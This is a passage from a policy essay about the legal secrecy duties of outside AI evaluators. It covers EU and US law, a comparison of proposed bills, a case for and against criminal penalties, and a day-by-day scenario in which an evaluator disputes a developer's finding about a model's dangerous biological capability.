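Article 78 requires every individual and organisation involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. It protects public security as well as trade secrets, so the evaluator who posted the dangerous prompt would break a statutory duty even if the prompt had no commercial value.

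Article 78 also makes an exception to its protection of trade secrets by referring to the EU's trade-secrets directive, which protects people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in the general public interest. The American immunity for whistleblowers is narrower and covers only suspected violations of law.

The AI Act sets no personal penalty for breaking Article 78. The EU treaties bind Commission officials to secrecy even after they leave, and officials who breach that duty can face disciplinary action. An outside expert's liability would probably depend on the terms of the appointment and the applicable national law. Eurostat's scheme has the same weakness.

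### Vetted researchers and company data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already gives outside researchers a legal status, "vetted researcher", that lets them get access to internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. They must use the data to study risks such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections, or to assess what companies do about those risks. The law does not give them a general right to test AI models.

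The regulator in the country where the platform is based grants the status for a particular project. For many of the largest American platforms, this is the Irish regulator. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, and show that they can keep the data secure and confidential. They must also commit to making their results freely available.

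This resembles British accreditation, since a public body checks both the researcher and the project. But a British data custodian can refuse to share its records, while a platform must comply with the regulator's request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it lacks the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. A platform that still refuses risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

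Under the Digital Services Act, a researcher who no longer meets the conditions for access can lose it after an investigation. The Act does not make a leak a crime, although data protection law and national law may apply. Its drafters evidently thought that vetting, security conditions and the threat of losing access were enough to justify forcing companies to share data. Leaking some of that data could embarrass a company or expose its users, but leaking model weights or a method for making weapons could do much more harm.

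The vetting scheme opened only on October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, and there appears to be no public EU-wide count of how many researchers regulators have approved or refused. The best-known dispute concerns a separate right in Article 40, which lets researchers study publicly accessible data without vetted status. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted such data. Researchers may therefore be unable to use a legal right of access until regulators enforce it firmly.

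### Oaths and personal penalties

The table compares what each measure requires of the people who see the confidential material. The penalties listed are for leaks, and exclude contract claims and general criminal law except where stated.

| Measure | Who holds the status | Oath or personal promise | Source of the secrecy duty | Personal penalty for a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 | Registered auditor | None | Contract, plus professional rules for accountants | None in the Act, but accountants may face discipline |
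| California, SB 813 | Designated organisation | None | Contract | None |
| Illinois Act | No official status | None, unless the developer requires one | Developer's terms | None in the audit provisions |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed organisation | None, unless the developer or regulations require one | Developer's terms | None |
| SAFE AI draft and MONITOR Act, if evaluators are federal employees | Government staff | Oath of office, which does not mention secrecy | Trade Secrets Act | Up to 1 year in prison under the Trade Secrets Act |
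| Anthropic's framework | Independent evaluator | None specified | Proposed duty not to copy, keep or disclose | None specified |
| EU AI Act, Articles 78 and 92 | Expert appointed by the Commission | None specified in these articles | The Act itself | None in the Act, but national law may apply |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researcher, for a particular project | Commitments in the application | Conditions of access | Loss of access |

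## Designing a legal secrecy duty for AI evaluators

A legislature could give AI evaluators a status like the one the Census Bureau gives economists, with official approval, a personal duty of secrecy and a criminal penalty for breaking it. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for AI that includes all of this. But people who want better outside testing have argued for several of these parts, and some of their arguments also count against such a status.

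### The case for a legal status

A criminal penalty for breaching confidentiality might persuade developers to give evaluators more access. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators are unlikely to leak information, but they warn that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and that a malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. Evaluators now often get little time and limited access. For example, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

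*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes backing auditors' duty of confidentiality with contractual, professional and, "where appropriate, legal sanctions". Its co-authors include Stephen Casper, Ben Bucknall and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law and AI, although contributors did not have to endorse every claim. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations also wanted auditors to have a duty of confidentiality and to face legal consequences for misconduct or negligence. They said so in a letter, quoted by the California Assembly committee, that opposed an earlier version of AB 1405.

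A statute could also replace terms that developers write. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators usually work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and the public sometimes doesn't learn who the evaluator was. They argue that standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. OpenAI has published some of its terms, so outsiders can examine them, but OpenAI still sets them. To test GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had to let OpenAI approve its report. By contrast, the *Digital Economy Act 2017* imposes the same secrecy duty on every accredited economist who uses tax records, and HMRC can't create a stricter offence for an economist whose conclusions it expects to dislike.

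A legislature could grant evaluators rights in return for accepting the secrecy duty. Anthropic (2026) wants the law to give them unredacted risk reports, access to the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. Evaluators who accepted criminal liability would have a strong claim to all of these.

How much a secrecy law would improve access depends on why developers withhold it. Charnock and colleagues also mention the staff time that evaluations take and the risk of disrupting a release, neither of which a secrecy law would reduce. In Australia, a severe penalty for breaching secrecy did not persuade data custodians to share much data.

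### The case against

The duty could silence evaluators who have something important to report. They already lack clear protection when they warn of a danger that breaks no law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026, Institute for Law and AI) criticises the same gap in the protection a draft federal bill would give AI companies' own employees. The threat of prison would put evaluators at greater risk. Good exceptions would help, but a cautious evaluator unsure whether one applied would probably stay quiet.

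A secrecy law would also reverse the default that some government testers recommend. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for as much openness as possible. According to a summary by UK AISI, the British institute, the paper says evaluators should explain their aims and methods but withhold sensitive details such as hazardous biological data and ways to defeat safeguards.

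Official status could also favour insiders. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) calls for legal and technical "safe harbors" that would protect outside researchers who test models in good faith from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. Companies already invite some outsiders to test unreleased models and give them free computing, but they choose whom to invite. The proposed protections would depend less on the company's approval. Accreditation might replace the company's list of favoured testers with the government's, and developers could use it as an excuse to ignore unaccredited researchers.

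Prosecutors could also end up punishing people for embarrassing a company. Brundage and colleagues already worry that an auditor might fear a lawsuit if honest findings hurt a developer's share price. Auditors usually have far less money than developers, so they may decline to examine the riskiest systems. They would have even more reason to decline if a disputed finding could lead to a criminal investigation.

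Hardly anyone on either side wants evaluators to publish model weights or instructions for making weapons. The two sides disagree mostly about whether evaluators should be able to publish their findings, so it matters a great deal which information the law protects.

### Where the comparison with statistics fails

Census law protects people who had to answer questions and were promised secrecy in return. A manufacturer that reports its research spending isn't under examination, and the economist using the data has no particular interest in that firm. An AI developer, however, is the subject of the evaluation and may also benefit most from the evaluator's silence. The users whose private conversations an evaluator might read are the closest equivalent to survey respondents. Those users deserve the kind of protection that tax records get, but this is no reason to protect the developer's reputation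 in the same way.

An economist can also publish useful results without identifying anyone. Staff remove any figure that reveals a single firm, and the economist can still publish the finding about tax credits and hiring. An evaluator's finding concerns one company's model and is of little use to the public without the name. A legislature therefore can't use the statistical test, which is whether a reader could work out whom the information describes. It has to sort information by the harm that disclosure would do.

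Nobody can undo a leak of model weights or of a tax return. But a leaked tax return mainly harms the person or firm it describes, while leaked weights could endanger strangers for years, even if the leaker is punished. Giving evaluators access to weights through a controlled interface is therefore much safer than relying on the threat of prison. Criminal penalties are more useful for protecting things that people can remember or write down, such as a way around a safeguard.

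*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", in which the evaluator and the developer each need information that the other wants to keep private. The evaluator may need access to the model's internal workings, while the developer may want to see the test questions. If the developer then trains the model on those questions, a high score no longer shows what the model can do on unfamiliar problems.

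SecureBio, which tests whether models have dangerous biological abilities, keeps some questions entirely to itself. It compares a model's scores on these private questions with its scores on other questions, which can reveal whether the model has seen the other questions before. Economists rarely need to hide anything like this from a statistical agency. A secrecy law for AI should therefore bind developers as well, and forbid them to keep or train on an evaluator's private tests without the evaluator's consent.

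### Whom to bind and who vets them

The law should bind individual evaluators as well as their organisations, because AI evaluators often work on their own computer systems, where neither a government agency nor the developer can supervise them closely. Eurostat already binds individuals for files that researchers keep at their own institutions. Binding only the organisation would be simpler, and an organisation can buy insurance, but it would not address the lack of close supervision. The duty should also cover former evaluators and subcontractors, since Brundage and colleagues expect audits to need specialists in fields such as biological weapons.

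Foreign evaluators need a clear rule on how export controls affect their tests. Bullock reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use. An accredited British evaluator, for example, should know before a test begins whether such an order would end it.

Developers know their own secrets best and have a reason to vet people carefully, but they also have a reason to prefer evaluators who cause little trouble. When companies choose and pay their own auditors, Bullock expects the auditors to compete to be the least demanding.

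Government could do the vetting or run the evaluations itself. Khan argues that because there are only about five leading developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry. Recruiting enough experts on public salaries would be difficult. Brundage and colleagues prefer a non-profit oversight body modelled on the one that supervises auditors of American public companies. This body would accredit auditors, inspect their work and remove those whose work was inadequate. The government would approve its standards, and the body could pay staff more than a government agency can.

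An oversight body of this kind seems the best choice, as long as neither developers nor auditors control its board. Anthropic suggests randomly assigning highly rated evaluators to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. The developer could still object to an evaluator who owned shares in a competitor or had poor security.

The law should require the status only for access that could do serious harm, such as access to a model without safeguards. Anyone should remain free to test released models and publish the results. This would address much of the worry about insiders, especially if the legislature at the same time enacted safe harbours for people without accreditation.

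### Which information to protect

The simplest rule would protect whatever the developer marks as confidential. Evaluators could follow it easily, but the developer could hide an unwelcome conclusion by marking it confidential. Khan makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, which would let developers withhold material to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. These categories are broad enough to cover almost anything.

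A fixed list would be safer, with different levels of protection:

| Information | Protection |
|---|---|
| Weights, working ways round safeguards, instructions for weapons or cyberattacks, and unfixed security flaws | Secret, with a criminal penalty |
| Users' private conversations | Secret, with a criminal penalty |
| Model design, training methods, costs and release plans | Secret, with civil penalties and loss of accreditation |
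| Conclusions about risk, the access the evaluator had, what the developer refused, and whether the developer disagrees | Free to publish after a short delay |

Trade-secret law would still cover an evaluator who sold training methods to a competitor. The new offence would mainly cover leaks that endanger other people.

An evaluator might be unable to explain why a safeguard fails without showing readers how to defeat it. In that case, the evaluator should publish the conclusion that the safeguard fails and give the explanation only to people with a right to see it.

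### Whether the developer may refuse

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading developers, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". When assessments are voluntary, a company that invites an evaluator is more likely to explain how its systems work, and a small company can avoid a large expense. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more.

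But a developer is most likely to refuse when it has something to hide. At a workshop reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence criticised the usual practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A right to refuse would let any developer that preferred this practice continue it.

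The largest developers should therefore have to admit an accredited evaluator, but should have some control over how the evaluator works. They could insist on company laptops, temporary accounts or a supervised room. If the two sides disagree about access, an independent mediator should decide quickly, because a dispute that lasts until after the release would amount to a refusal. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

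### What evaluators must report

Evaluators should have to tell a government agency about a serious danger within 72 hours of deciding that it exists, which is the deadline in the FRONTIER Act's July text. They should tell the developer at the same time, since it can act fastest. An individual who disagrees with their managers should have an independent right to report.

A rule for reporting incidents isn't enough, because it can miss dangerous test results. Anthropic's framework would give developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", such as the theft of weights or a loss of control that injures someone. A test showing that a model could help make a weapon would not count, because no such event has occurred.

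The agency should also receive the evaluator's unredacted final report. Khan recommends that developers file their own reports confidentially so that a regulator can check whether they are complete, and the same reasoning applies here. The drawback is that a single theft from the agency could expose the secrets of every major developer. Evaluators should therefore leave weapons instructions and bypass methods on the developer's system, where agency staff can inspect them.

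Evaluators should have to report their own security failures too. After a misconfigured test at Irregular gave models access to the internet, OpenAI said the security around models must improve as they become more capable. As with statistical researchers, evaluators who report an accident promptly should face a lighter penalty than those who hide it.

### What they may publish, and when

If the developer must approve a report, it can block criticism, but evaluators who can publish at once may reveal a secret by accident or announce a result that turns out to be wrong. A fixed delay before publication gives the developer time to correct errors without giving it a veto.

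Some evaluators already work this way. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information, but the developers have no authority to remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes a similar arrangement for outside reviews of its risk reports. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a nearly complete report. The publication terms closely match those in its policy framework, so reviewers can also complain about how the company treated them. However, Anthropic promises a full review only when a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model above a certain level of ability. Its executives, its board or the trust that helps govern it decide whether the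 redactions are significant.

Thirty days seems a reasonable limit for conclusions. The oversight body would settle disputes about redactions within that time. If the developer released the model sooner, the evaluator should be able to publish a warning immediately.

Technical details can stay secret for longer. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and a similar period would suit most methods for testing a model. Instructions that would help someone build a weapon should stay secret permanently.

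OpenAI says that when it finds flaws in other companies' software, it may share information with appropriate third parties even if the software maker hasn't consented. Evaluators who find a danger in an OpenAI model should be able to do the same.

### Defences and lesser penalties

The law should protect anyone who tells the agency about a danger in good faith, whether or not the developer has broken a law. Bullock favours the test in Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers disclosures to the government about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Contract terms that prevent such reports should also be unenforceable, as Anthropic's framework proposes for reports by employees and contractors.

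Evaluators should have a defence if they reasonably believed that the information was already public or that the law didn't protect it. They also need to be able to speak to a lawyer, who would then have the same duty of secrecy.

Giving protected information to a journalist is a harder case. A broad defence would make the duty very uncertain, but without any defence an agency could suppress a warning by ignoring it. A narrow defence could apply if the evaluator had already reported the danger to the agency, the danger was imminent, and the evaluator revealed only what was needed to warn people. It should never cover model weights or weapons instructions, since publishing them would increase the danger.

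The oversight body should handle most breaches without involving a prosecutor. It could require retraining, restrict an evaluator to supervised work, suspend them or withdraw their accreditation. It could also fine an organisation that ignored security warnings. These penalties should deter breaches, since evaluators depend on access at least as much as statistical researchers do.

Suspending an evaluator can silence a critic, so the developer's complaint shouldn't trigger suspension automatically. The oversight body should first find some evidence of a breach, and a suspended evaluator should still be able to report dangers to the agency.

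Criminal charges should require proof that someone knowingly or recklessly disclosed information from the table's first two rows, or deliberately misused a model. An evaluator who wrote malware using a model that had no safeguards would commit an offence even if they leaked nothing. The developer could report a suspected crime, but a prosecutor should have to consult the oversight body before bringing a charge. Developers should also face penalties if they retaliate against an evaluator for an honest finding.

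### A disputed finding, day by day

Suppose an accredited evaluator is testing an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. On day 1 the evaluator concludes that the model could guide a novice through most of the steps needed to make a dangerous virus. The developer disagrees, arguing that the test gave the model too many hints and that the safeguards in the public version will block such requests anyway. It plans to release the model on day 45.

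First suppose that the evaluator has only a contract like METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that no statute requires a report. The evaluator may tell people the following:

| Day | Regulator | Colleagues | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, unless the developer agrees | Those whom the contract allows to see the results | Nothing |
| 3 | Nothing, unless the developer agrees or the evaluator suspects a crime or other violation of law | The same people | Nothing |
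| 30 | The same as on day 3 | The same people | Only what the developer approves |
| 90 | Results from testing the released model, plus anything permitted earlier | Anyone, about results from the released model | Results from testing the released model |

Even the exception for suspected violations is uncertain, because the immunity in American trade-secret law may not stop a claim for breach of contract. A court might refuse to enforce the agreement against someone who warned of a deadly danger, but few evaluators would want to rely on that.

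By day 30 the evaluator has a draft report, and the developer can remove the main conclusion because it relies on non-public information. The evaluator can refuse to publish a misleading version, but may be unable to explain why. If no report is published, the public could easily assume that the evaluator found nothing.

After the release, the evaluator can test the public version like anyone else. But its safeguards may hide the ability, and the evaluator can't reveal what the unguarded version did. The developer might also accuse the evaluator of using confidential knowledge to design the new tests.

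A better contract, with terms like those in Anthropic's policy, would let the evaluator publish a critical assessment by day 30. But the developer would still choose the terms, and could offer different ones next time.

Now suppose that the legislature has adopted the status and rules proposed here:

| Day | Regulator | Colleagues | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The finding and the evidence, if the evaluator is ready to report | Accredited people on the project and any accredited specialist they need | Nothing, unless the developer releases the model early |
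| 3 | The finding and the evidence, since the 72-hour deadline is about to expire | The same people, plus a second accredited team that repeats the test | Nothing, unless the developer releases the model early |
| 30 | The final report, with a response to the developer's objections | Accredited evaluators who test similar models elsewhere | The conclusion, a summary of the evidence, any limits on access and the developer's objections |
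| 90 | Whether later tests show that the danger remains | Anyone, about whatever is public | The testing method as well, but nothing that would help someone make the virus |

The evaluator is not allowed to speak publicly in the first few days because the developer could be right. Evaluators sometimes overestimate what a model can do, and a second team can check whether the hints explain the result. The agency still learns of the danger well before the release, even if the evaluator's managers would prefer to wait.

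On day 30, 15 days before the release, the public learns that a qualified evaluator considers the model dangerous and why the developer disagrees. If the second team couldn't reproduce the result, the report should include that too. An evaluator who made an honest mistake should face criticism from other experts but not prosecution.

The evaluator would commit a crime by posting the model's instructions for making the virus, whether on day 1 or day 90. Telling a journalist on day 3 that the model is dangerous would break the publication rule and could lead to suspension, but it wouldn't be a crime, because that conclusion is not on the list of information protected by criminal law.

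The evaluator's status would ensure that officials and the public heard the warning, but the developer could still release the model on day 45 unless the agency had a separate power to delay or restrict it. Bullock found it unclear what would happen under the Great American AI Act if an auditor judged a developer's safety measures inadequate.
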